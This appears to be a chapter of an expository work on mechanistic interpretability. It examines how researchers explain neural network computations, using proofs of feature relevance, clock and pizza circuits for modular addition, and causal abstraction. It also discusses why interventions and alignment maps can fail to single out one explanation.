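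Features of this kind belong to a stand-in for the model, and the stand-in may not match the model. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) proved upper bounds on the mismatch when words in a sentence are replaced with synonyms. In GPT-2 the mismatch grew in later layers, arguably until the features were no longer meaningful. Retraining one stand-in reduced the bound by about 90%, but even then they could guarantee the survival of only two or three of its 20 strongest features under a change of wording. They attribute this to GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next token in 21% of cases when they replaced a single word. They also had to analyze each layer separately, because current verification programs cannot handle the whole model.

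Gross and colleagues suggest replacing the worst-case guarantee with the heuristic arguments of *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), which treat quantities as unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that estimates a network's average output from its weights, without running the network on any input. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method outperformed random sampling with the same amount of computation, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. However, these networks had random weights, not trained ones, and one cannot tell from an average output which units are responsible for it.

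### Why proofs of relevance need the weights

The proofs about softmax and rescaling hold for every setting of the weights. A proof that holds for every setting can't show that a hidden unit makes a difference, because nothing later in the network depends on the unit when all its output weights are zero. A proof that a unit or feature makes a difference therefore has to use facts about the particular weights.

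The models that find the largest number show what such a proof involves. Suppose, to simplify, that the head copies every number with equal strength and nothing else affects the output. On the input (50, 49, 49, 49), the attention ratio of 3.4 to 1 gives 50 about 53% of the attention, so the model answers 50. If the attention score rose by 1 from each number to the next, instead of 1.24, the ratio would be 2.7 to 1. The three 49s would then get 52% of the attention between them, and the model would answer 49. The size of this step is therefore a difference-maker for the answer, which changes at a ratio of exactly 3. The architecture allows any step size, so only the trained weights can show whether a model's ratio is above or below 3.

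*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) automates proofs that the parts of a circuit are necessary. It applies verification programs to image models, and the proofs cover every image within a small distance of the chosen examples. Such a proof shows that a part is necessary only given the other parts that stay in place. In the paper's toy example, exclusive-or combines the outputs of several parts, and the correct answer is always x2. A circuit of three parts that compute x2, x1 and x1 gives the right answer because the two copies of x1 cancel. Removing any one part makes the circuit fail, but removing both copies of x1 leaves a circuit that works. Hadad and colleagues therefore also define a stricter standard, under which removing any group of parts must make the circuit fail.

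Once someone has the weights, it can be easier to prove that a unit matters than that it doesn't. Two calculations, one with the unit's original value and one with a different value, are enough to show that it matters on some input. Proving that it never matters requires an argument that covers every input, which is easy only when the algebra provides one. But comparing the two calculations is already an intervention, done on paper instead of on a running network.

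## The test case of modular addition

Much of the research on whether a formula can explain a trained network concerns one small task, addition modulo p. For many networks trained on this task, a trigonometric formula describes how they score their answers. Researchers have looked inside the networks for the parts that carry out the formula, but they agree less about those parts than about the formula itself.

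### The formula and the weights

Addition modulo p works like adding hours on a clock with p hours. The numbers run from 0 to p − 1, and counting starts again at 0 on reaching p. With p = 12, 10 + 3 gives 1, because 13 is one more than 12.

A network for this task gives each candidate answer c a score and outputs the candidate with the highest score. According to the formula, the score is a sum of terms of the form

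cos(2πk(a + b − c) / p),

with one term for each whole number k in a small set. The number k is the term's *frequency*, which is how many times the numbers from 0 to p − 1 wrap around the circle. With p = 5, a = 2, b = 4 and the single frequency k = 1, the scores are:

| Candidate c | a + b − c | Angle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 432°, the same as 72° | 0.31 |
| 1 | 5 | 360° | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 288° | 0.31 |
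| 3 | 3 | 216° | −0.81 |
| 4 | 2 | 144° | −0.81 |

A cosine equals 1 only when its angle is a whole number of turns. If p is prime and k is not a multiple of p, only the right answer gives such an angle, so it always has the largest cosine.

For a larger p, the right answer barely outscores the best wrong one at a single frequency. With p = 113, some wrong answer scores 0.998 whichever frequency is used, while the right answer scores 1. Adding frequencies helps because a wrong answer that scores well at one frequency usually scores badly at another. With the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong one about 2.6.

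A network can compute these scores because of a trigonometric identity:

cos(x − y) = cos x cos y + sin x sin y.

The network needs to compute only two numbers from the inputs, the cosine and sine of the sum's angle x. For 2 + 4 these are 0.31 and 0.95. The output weights can store the cosine and sine of each candidate's angle y.

The identity is necessarily true, but no theorem guarantees that a particular network's weights will encode those cosines and sines. For p = 5, a network could give the same outputs by storing all 25 answers in a lookup table. Networks that use the formula also differ in their frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces a network's frequencies to its random starting weights.

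### Inside a network that adds modulo 113

The formula comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP of 512 neurons to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon fitted its training pairs but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100%, an example of grokking.

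The network first turns each number into a vector, called its *embedding*. Nanda and colleagues found that the embeddings consisted almost entirely of sines and cosines at six of the 56 possible frequencies. Later parts of the network used the five that appear in the calculation above. MLP activations along ten directions, two for each of these five frequencies, closely followed the cosine and sine of the sum's angle. The formula accounted for 95% of the variance in the output scores.

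To check that the network relied on this structure, they altered it and measured the loss. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right answer. A perfect network has a loss of zero, and one that assigns equal probability to all 113 answers has a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the activations of 433 neurons with fitted trigonometric formulas | 0.00000025 |
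| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP's activations | 0.00000012 |
| Remove the ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |
| Remove all but the five frequencies from the output scores | 0.00000007 |

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly, while removing any of the others did no harm.

Removing a frequency from the output scores edits the answer after the network has produced it, so it shows which parts of the scores matter but not how the network computes them. The tests on the ten directions are better evidence about difference-makers, because they alter activations that the network goes on to use. Without those directions, the network did worse than guessing. The other frequencies also make a small difference, since removing all of them lowered the loss.

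The same network also shows that right answers can have different internal causes at different times. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* uses it as a case study in how networks learn an algorithm. For roughly the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its training pairs without using the five frequencies. Over the next 8,000, it gradually built the trigonometric procedure, and then it shed what it had memorised. It answered the training pairs correctly both before and after the change, but only the later network depended on the five frequencies to do so.

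### Clocks and pizzas

The tests on the ten directions leave open how the network gets from two inputs to the angle of their sum. Nanda and colleagues' answer is that it multiplies, using a second identity:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

An attention layer can multiply because its attention weights and the vectors it moves can both depend on the inputs. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares an ordinary transformer with one whose attention weights are constant, which prevents this kind of multiplication. Both models learned to add modulo 59. The paper concludes that the ordinary transformer uses the *clock* algorithm, which adds angles, and that the other uses a different one, the *pizza* algorithm.

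The pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle. With p = 5 and k = 1, the number 2 is at (−0.81, 0.59) and the number 4 is at (0.31, −0.95), so their midpoint is (−0.25, −0.18). All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the line identifies the sum. To turn the midpoint into scores, the network can use absolute values, which ReLU units compute easily, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The score for candidate c is then approximately

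|cos(πk(a − b) / p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c) / p).

The second factor is the clock's score. The first depends on how far apart the inputs are. The pairs (2, 4) and (3, 3) both add up to 1 modulo 5, but only the clock gives them the same scores:

| Algorithm and pair | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 | c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock, (2, 4) | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| Clock, (3, 3) | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
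| Pizza, (2, 4) | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.10 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Pizza, (3, 3) | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 |

The answer is 1 in every row, so a researcher could not tell the algorithms apart from the answers alone, but could do so with an interchange intervention. Suppose the researcher runs each idealised network on (2, 4) and overwrites its intermediate point with the one from (3, 3). In the clock, that point encodes the angle of the sum, which is the same for both pairs, so nothing changes. In the pizza, the midpoint moves out to (−0.81, −0.59) and the top score rises from 0.31 to 1. The distance between the inputs therefore makes a difference only inside the pizza network.

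Zhong and colleagues relied mainly on the pattern of scores. When they restricted the constant-attention network's embeddings to a single circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores and the clock formula about 75%. They also found the weakness expected from averaging. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre even though their sums are 8 and 10. The constant-attention network was right on only 32.8% of inputs with one circle. With three circles it was right on 91.4%, because pairs that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. The ordinary transformer was right on every input with three circles.

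The researchers then trained many transformers whose attention was partway between constant and ordinary. Networks with attention closer to ordinary were more likely to learn the clock, and the wider the network, the closer to ordinary its attention had to be for it to learn the clock instead of the pizza. This is experimental evidence about why a network learns one algorithm instead of the other, and the trigonometry could not have provided it.

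Some networks used neither. Among the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy on held-out pairs, only 34% had embeddings that met Zhong and colleagues' strict test for a circle. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. Circular structure does recur often across studies of modular addition, and *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes it as a robust regularity, but perfect accuracy does not guarantee it.

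### One algorithm or several

The trigonometric account extends beyond transformers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a model that generates an image of the answer combines periodic features using trigonometric identities. Such results raise the possibility that all these networks use a single algorithm.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, claim to have found such an algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. A prime modulus such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors like 7 and 13. Instead, each frequency picks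 out a group of candidate answers that are close together on its circle, and the right answer is the one that several frequencies favour together.

The theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs to give the correct answer a comfortable lead grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The clocks, pizzas and MLPs that McCracken and colleagues trained followed that pattern. When they replaced the inputs to every neuron in MLPs of up to four layers with fitted sine waves, accuracy stayed at 100%. Deeper transformers needed extra terms after the first layer.

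Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, challenge the distinction between clock and pizza more directly. They point out that if small networks learned unrelated circuits for one task, a large language model might contain many such circuits for the same task. They studied 703 networks with one hidden layer and downloaded trained clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both sets, the inputs to the MLP neurons of a given frequency formed a filled disc, as midpoints do, whereas the clock algorithm would put them on the edge of a circle. The researchers conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

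That is strong evidence against the original description of the clock network's first layer, but weaker evidence that the two networks work alike throughout. Zhong and colleagues had rated networks from 0 to 1 by how little the right answer's score depends on the distance between the inputs. Their clock network rated 0.85 and their pizza network 0.17, a gap that the shared disc does not by itself account for.

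Another of the architectures in the 2025 study keeps the two embeddings separate instead of adding them. Its first layer then has four coordinates for each frequency:

(cos x, sin x, cos y, sin y).

The points form a torus, and adding the first coordinate to the third and the second to the fourth gives the disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues therefore treat disc and torus as versions of one structure. But the two allow different interventions, because a researcher can change the first input's angle without changing the second's on the torus, but can change only the combined point on the disc.

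Whether such networks share an algorithm depends on how much detail counts as part of the algorithm. McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to a standard graph search method, which programmers can implement with different data structures. In terms of causal abstraction, their account has fewer internal variables than the clock or pizza accounts, so it can be true of more networks.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* compares networks without first naming their algorithms. The method makes variants of each network by altering parts that do not affect its behaviour, then checks whether the activations of two networks differ more than those of two variants of the same network. The researchers tested it on six hand-written procedures for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sorted the list and two counted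 duplicates. On a scale from 0 to 1, the different sorting procedures had an average similarity of 0.43 to one another, but only 0.01 to the counting ones. So "the same algorithm" may be a matter of degree, and clock and pizza networks could be partly alike.

### Two accounts of the same shuffles

A more awkward disagreement concerns networks that combine shuffles. Five cards have 120 possible orders, and two shuffles in a row have the same effect as a single shuffle. The shuffles form what mathematicians call a *group*, and addition modulo p is another example.

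*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that networks trained on group multiplication represent each element as a matrix and multiply the matrices. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, so the proposal generalises the earlier account. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) recreated the set-up for shuffles of five and six items and concluded instead that the neurons sort shuffles into classes called *cosets*, such as all the shuffles that move a particular item to a particular position.

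Suppose a network has to work out whether two shuffles in a row move card 1 to position 5. They do if the first moves card 1 to some position and the second moves whatever is in that position to position 5. Stander and colleagues describe a neuron that adds one number for each shuffle:

| Position in between | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First shuffle moves card 1 here | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
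| Second shuffle moves the card here to position 5 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The sum is zero exactly when both shuffles pick out the same position in between. A ReLU unit also turns negative sums into zero, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to detect negative sums. Twenty-five such questions, one for each pairing of card and position, are enough to identify any of the 120 shuffles. Stander and colleagues tested their account with causal experiments inspired by Geiger and colleagues, but they warn that it is very hard to be confident about conclusions even in such a simple setting.

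*Evaluating Explanations* uses this dispute to argue that the field needs explicit standards for choosing between explanations, since both accounts seemed valid but proposed inconsistent mechanisms. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, suggest that the accounts were incomplete. They found that the matrices in the first account rearrange a small, fixed set of vectors that the network has learned. For shuffles of five cards, the simplest such set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and each matrix rearranges the vectors in the same way that the corresponding shuffle rearranges the cards. A researcher can therefore describe the same weights as multiplying matrices or as tracking positions.

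Wu and colleagues tested their account by turning it into proofs of accuracy, the method that Gross and colleagues used for networks that find the largest number. For shuffles of five items, the proofs ran three times faster than checking every input, and they guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone. These results favour the combined account for the networks with tight bounds, but they do not show that the earlier accounts were false, because a true but partial description can also fail to yield a bound. For the other 55% of networks, the account may be incomplete or the bound may be too loose.

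### How the four positions read the case

For someone who follows Lange, trigonometry explains best where it holds for every setting of the weights. The weakness of the pizza algorithm is a good example. A network that adds points from one circle and treats its two inputs alike can only compute totals of the form

A(cos x + cos y) + B(sin x + sin y),

which equals

2 cos((x − y)/2) × [A cos((x + y)/2) + B sin((x + y)/2)].

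If x and y are opposite, the first cosine is zero, so the total is zero whatever A and B are. This is an explanation by constraint, because no amount of training could make the network distinguish opposite pairs on one circle.

A proof that every network that learns the task must use the trigonometric formula would support a much bolder claim for constraint. McCracken and colleagues cite a partial result by Morwani and colleagues, who showed that in certain networks with one hidden layer, the solution that gives right answers the largest margin over wrong ones uses every frequency. But networks with trainable embeddings or more layers typically use only a few, and McCracken and colleagues say they do not know why. The networks without circular embeddings also count against the bolder claim.

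On the counterfactual account, the formula explains because it shows what the scores depend on. It can also predict the effect of an ablation. In the equal-weight calculation for p = 113, removing frequency 52 would cut the right answer's lead over the next-highest score from 2.4 to about 0.8, and the next-highest scores would belong to the numbers 16 places away. If researchers made such predictions from the measured size of each frequency and then found that the predicted numbers gained on the right answer, that would favour this account over one that only shows why the right answer scores highest. It also matters what is being explained. Strevens's procedure would drop the difference between clock and pizza from an explanation of why the answer to 2 + 4 is 1, but not from an explanation of why that answer's score is 0.31.

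Buijsman could accept all these results by treating the ablations as changes to the specification. He and the supporters of the causal view expect the same loss after the ten directions are removed, so no ablation on these networks could favour one view over the other.

The causal view requires more than a match between the formula and the scores. Suppose a network appears to encode the angle of the sum in some of its activations. A researcher could run it on 2 + 4 modulo 5 and set those activations to their values for 1 + 2. If the answer changes from 1 to 3, the network uses the angle as the formula describes. If the answer stays at 1, the formula may still describe every output, but the network doesn't use those activations to produce them.

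## Whether interventions single out one set of difference-makers

Patching the activations that seem to encode an angle tests one description of a network. A positive result supports that description less if a rival description with different variables would pass its own tests equally well. Geiger and colleagues raise this problem using the circuit that compares two pairs of bits.

### One circuit with two sets of variables

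In that circuit, P1 and P2 record whether the first and second pairs agree, and the answer C is 1 if P1 equals P2. Geiger and colleagues describe another circuit with variables D1 and D2. D1 is the same as P1. D2 is 1 if P1 equals P2, but the circuit computes D2 directly from the four input bits, and C copies D2.

| Input | P1, P2 | D1, D2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pairs agree | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
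| Only the first agrees | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Only the second agrees | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Both differ | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |

Each description can be recovered from the other, since P2 is 1 exactly when D1 equals D2. But on the input (0, 0, 0, 0), setting P1 to 0 changes the answer from 1 to 0, while setting D1 to 0 leaves the answer at 1 because C depends only on D2. Agreement in the first pair is therefore a difference-maker in one circuit but not in the other.

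The results differ because the two interventions hold different things fixed, as with the sum and gap of the toy network's units. Setting D1 to 0 while D2 stays at 1 amounts to setting both P1 and P2 to 0. To reproduce the effect of setting P1 to 1, someone working with the second circuit has to set D1 to 1 and also replace the function for D2, so that D2 indicates only whether the second pair agrees. (Geiger and colleagues list these changes under setting the variable to 0, apparently by mistake. For 0, D2 would have to be 1 when the second pair differs.)

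If each variable must correspond to a group of units, the bit network favours P1 and P2. The units u1 and u2 show whether the first pair agrees, but patching them changes the answer, so they cannot be D1. The unit v3 in the second hidden layer also shows whether the first pair agrees, but it cannot be D1 either. On (0, 0, 1, 0), raising v3 from 0 to 1 lowers the total from 0.01 to −0.98, which changes the answer from 0 to 1.

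Trained networks rarely keep their variables in separate units, so Geiger and colleagues let researchers translate the activations into other variables. Their minimum condition for carrying out a computation allows any translation that loses no information. By that standard, the second circuit carries out the first circuit's computation, though they admit many people would deny this.

### A proof that unrestricted maps fit any algorithm

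An *alignment map* is the function that translates a network's activations into the values of a simple model's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, consider maps with two steps. An invertible function replaces the activations in a layer with equally many new numbers, and the researcher then assigns groups of these numbers to the variables. They prove that if any invertible function is acceptable, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

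- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as texts of finite length can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The result covers interventions that copy in values from other inputs. An invented example shows how the proof works. Suppose a hidden layer has two units that each copy one of two bits, and the network answers 1 if the units are less than 0.5 apart. One procedure stores the first bit in a variable V and compares V with the second bit. An alternative procedure also stores the first bit in V but computes the answer without using V.

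The map gives each input a label and writes the label twice, so that (0, 0) becomes (1, 1), (0, 1) becomes (2, 2), (1, 0) becomes (3, 3) and (1, 1) becomes (4, 4). The first number stands for V and the second for everything else. Suppose a researcher runs the network on (0, 0) but replaces V with its value from (1, 0), which gives (3, 1). No ordinary run produces this pair, so the map can translate it back into any activations not already in use. Either procedure can therefore pass with a suitable map, since activations of (0.1, 0.9) give the answer 0, as the procedure that uses V predicts, and activations of (0.9, 0.95) give 1, as its rival predicts.

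The map in this example is little more than a lookup table. Four of its 16 possible pairs of labels occur in ordinary runs, and someone has to choose activations for the other 12 by checking what the network outputs. Sutter and colleagues call their general construction an extreme form of overfitting.

The bit network violates the assumption that different inputs produce different activations, which is why its activations could rule out a procedure that compares x1 with x3. Activations may rule out fewer procedures in larger networks. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random starting weights almost surely produce different activations for different inputs.

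The theorem revives a worry raised by Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who argued that, on a loose enough standard, almost any physical object runs almost any program. David Chalmers and others answered by requiring the object's parts to have the same causal structure as the program. According to Geiger and colleagues, the theorem strengthens the original argument because it applies even with causal requirements of this kind. They also suggest that the proof is useful as a recipe for controlling a network through the concepts of any algorithm that solves its task. In the two-bit example, though, the recipe works only for someone who already knows which activations produce which answer, and it controls the output without showing how the network normally reaches it.

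### Maps for networks that have learned nothing

Because a proof that a map exists does not show that anyone would find it, Sutter and colleagues trained maps on one set of interventions and tested them on another. One task was a version of the pair comparison in which each item is a list of four numbers. The network had three layers of 16 units and was right on more than 99% of inputs. They compared maps that left the units as they were, linear maps that rotated or reflected the activations, and non-linear maps made from a separate invertible neural network.

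For the algorithm that compares each pair and then compares the results, linear maps were much less accurate in the third layer than in earlier ones, but non-linear maps were close to perfect in every layer. Whether a researcher concludes that the network still stores the two comparisons in the third layer can therefore depend on the choice of map. Even on a network with random weights, the most complex map predicted more than 80% of the interventions correctly.

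They also tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million parameters, on completing a sentence with the right name. Their algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the person giving something is named first or second. Only the two larger models learned the task, but non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on untrained models of every size. The untrained models cannot do the task, so they do not meet the theorem's last assumption. The ability to pick the right name must have come largely from training the map.

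An algorithm that copies the first item and then computes the answer in a single step was harder to fit, staying at about 50% with all three types of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the maps being too small. So although some possible map fits any algorithm, researchers can train a fitting map for only some of them.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, treat such findings as part of a wider pattern. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that predicted the emotional content of the pictures, because the analysis did not correct for the large number of comparisons. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a version of the language model BERT with random weights.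 Several of the main directions in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance.

The BERT example involves no interventions, so it is evidence against probes, not patching. A network with random weights still responds differently to different words, and some words are more common in positive reviews. The activations can therefore carry information about sentiment even though the network has never learned to use it. Interventions were supposed to distinguish carrying information from using it, so the results with untrained Pythia models are more worrying.

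### Counting the rivals in a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed exclusive-or. They searched for explanations in two ways. In the first, they found every circuit that still computes exclusive-or after the rest of the network is deleted, then listed every way of reading each circuit's units as logic gates. In the second, they started from an algorithm and looked for groups of units that match its variables under interchange interventions.

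| What they counted in one network | Number |
|---|---|
| Circuits that compute exclusive-or on their own | 85 |
| Consistent readings of those circuits as logic gates | 45,543 |
| Perfect matches for just two candidate algorithms | 159 |

The same unit can be read as computing different functions, depending on which activations count as "true". Suppose a unit adds two bits, so that its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It computes "or" if every value above 0.5 counts as "true", and "and" if only values above 1.5 do.

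As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decrease levelled off after four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

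Not all of these counts represent conflicts. If a network has two parts that can each compute exclusive-or, each would be enough on its own. The matches are a more serious problem because each comes with successful interventions, and the two algorithms have different intermediate steps. Even so, some matches may describe different stages or copies of the same information.

Redundancy also causes the opposite error. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) points out that tests of counterfactual dependence can miss a cause when several causes are each sufficient for the effect. Suppose a network outputs 1 if either of two units is on, and both are on. Switching off either one alone doesn't change the output, so a researcher who tests them one at a time would find no difference-maker. The paper adds that dependence in networks is not always transitive. In the toy network, for example, h2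 depends on x2 and the output depends on h2, but the output does not depend on x2.

### Patches along a dormant direction

Researchers usually look for variables in directions of the activation space with *distributed alignment search*, which trains a linear map so that patches have the effects an algorithm predicts. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that a patch can succeed in a direction the network does not ordinarily use. (This is Georg Lange, not the philosopher Marc Lange.)

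Suppose a layer has two activations. The later weights multiply the first by zero, so it has no effect on the answer. If the second is above 0.5, the model answers "Paris" instead of "Rome". The activations are (2, 0) on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and (0, 0) on one about the Colosseum, so only the first distinguishes the prompts. Makelov and colleagues call the second activation's direction dormant because it could affect the answer but is 0 on both prompts. Some other part of the model normally supplies the answer.

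A researcher runs the Colosseum prompt and copies in only the part of the Eiffel Tower activations that lies along the diagonal (1, 1). This part is (1, 1), so the second activation becomes 1 and the model answers "Paris". Copying the whole layer instead gives (2, 0), and the model still answers "Rome". The first result alone makes it look as if the diagonal encodes the landmark's location.

The activations (2, 0) can also be described as the sum of (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose effects on the second activation cancel. On this description, the diagonal does carry the location, and a patch that copies only one of the two parts stops them from cancelling. Overwriting h2 had the same effect in the toy network, where x2 does take two routes that cancel. Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that this happens in language models, because their results suggest that nearly every MLP layer between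 two communicating parts would need to contain such a cancelling pair.

In the name-completion task, they found a misleading direction of this type. It seemed to encode the position of a name, but it lay in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the behaviour. They also found a direction in the running total between layers that did encode the position, and they confirmed this with further experiments on the mechanism. In work on editing facts, they showed that a patch along one direction is approximately equivalent to a simple change to the weights. This helps explain why researchers could edit facts in layers where the facts did not seem to be stored.

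The developers of distributed alignment search replied in 2024. According to Méloux and colleagues, they argued, among other things, that people can still use an explanation found by their method to predict and manipulate the model. This is a good defence if the question is how to change the answer to "Paris", but a weaker one if the question is why the model normally answers "Paris", since the dormant activation is 0 whichever landmark the prompt mentions. Patching the whole layer exposes the problem in the example, and is easy to do.

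### A misleading model with a simple map

The maps in the theorem are very complicated, but simple maps are not always safe either. The LessWrong post *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* gives a counterexample. Its system has inputs X1 and X2, an internal variable X3 that copies X1, and an output X5 that copies X3. The simple model is a chain in which Y1 determines Y2, and Y2 determines Y3. The map matches Y2 to X3 and Y3 to X5, but it matches Y1 to X2, which has no effect on the output.

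The simple model passes if the two inputs are always equal. On (0, 0), for example, setting X3 to 1 makes the output 1, and setting Y2 to 1 makes Y3 equal 1. But the cause in the simple model is the wrong input, so the model fails on (1, 0).

One commenter proposes adding the condition that X1 equals X2 to the explanation. The post's author replies that the condition makes the predictions correct but does not make X2 the cause. That seems right, because someone who wanted to change the output would still be misled about which input to change. From the condition, she could learn only that the explanation does not cover her attempt.

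### Restricting the maps

The most common response to these problems is to allow only linear maps. This rules out the recarved circuit in some cases. Suppose a layer encodes P1 and P2 along two directions and nothing else. D2 is 1 when P1 and P2 are equal, and no weighted sum of them with a threshold can compute that, for the same reason that none can compute exclusive-or. A linear map could therefore recover P1 and P2 from that layer but not D2.

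The evidence from training also favours linear maps. Sutter and colleagues followed the 410-million-parameter Pythia model through training and found that it began to learn the name task at around step 3,000. The most complex non-linear map had nearly perfect accuracy from the start of training, while the linear map's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot formally justify the inference. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model, so they too may learn part of the task.

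Whether networks store their variables linearly is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between networks. Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly. But they cite small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences by storing each symbol as a direction and its position as a length. Sutter and colleagues also point out that it would be circular to test for linear storage using only a method that assumes it.

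Even where the assumption holds, restricting the maps removes only the rivals that depend on a lookup table, and many others remain. The toy network's units are related to their sum and gap by a linear map, but the two pairs give different lists of difference-makers. The misleading directions that Makelov and colleagues found are also linear, and the map in the LessWrong puzzle reads off individual variables. Méloux and colleagues found their 159 matches without rotating the activations.

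A less rigid approach is to allow maps of any complexity but penalize the complex ones. The 12 arbitrary entries in the two-bit example would then count against that map, whereas "P1 is 1 if u1 equals u2" is a single short rule. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers tried several versions of this idea for probes without agreeing on one. Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra unit is a good enough reason to reject a completely different explanation.

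### New inputs and new networks

Another response is to judge an explanation by how well it predicts behaviour in new situations. This is good at detecting maps that have memorised their training data. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it with another, its accuracy was low, a problem that testing on new sentences with the same names had not revealed. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes a private test set with names and objects that do not appear in its public data.

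Generalisation is central to Geiger and colleagues' answer. They are inclined to accept that meeting their permissive condition is enough for a system to carry out a computation, but not enough to predict what the system will do elsewhere. Suppose a child can compare pairs of shapes and faces, and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If she compares each pair separately, she should be able to do the task with arrows too. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and others in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a language model would still answer a question about prices correctly when the currency was changed.

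New inputs also solve the LessWrong puzzle, since (1, 0) exposes the error. But they cannot guarantee uniqueness. A commenter on the post shows that for any finite set of inputs on which a simple model works, one can construct a system that behaves the same way on those inputs and differently on another. New inputs also cannot separate the two versions of the bit circuit, because both give the same answer on all 16 four-bit inputs.

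*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* compares families of networks instead of choosing an explanation. It counts two interpretations as equivalent if every network that carries out one also carries out the other. Sun and Toneva applied their method to the hand-written procedures for checking lists and to GPT-2 and Pythia models that complete sentences with names. Earlier work had found that these two model families use different circuits. Although the models ranged from 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters, the average similarity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between them.

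This is useful evidence that "the same mechanism" is more than a matter of taste. But the method can only show whether two networks share an interpretation, without identifying that interpretation. It also depends on having found the right circuit, since its variants of a network differ only outside that circuit. Finding the circuit is one of the steps for which Méloux and colleagues found many solutions. Because the method measures how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into another's, it is largely insensitive to differences such as the one between the toy network's units and their sum and gap.

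### Explanations as estimates

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. A researcher would state the possible explanations in advance, infer which ones fit a sample of the network's computations, and report the uncertainty. In statistics, a quantity is *identifiable* if different values of it would produce different patterns of data. If two explanations predict the same results for everything a researcher can observe or do, a larger sample cannot distinguish them, and an honest researcher would report both.

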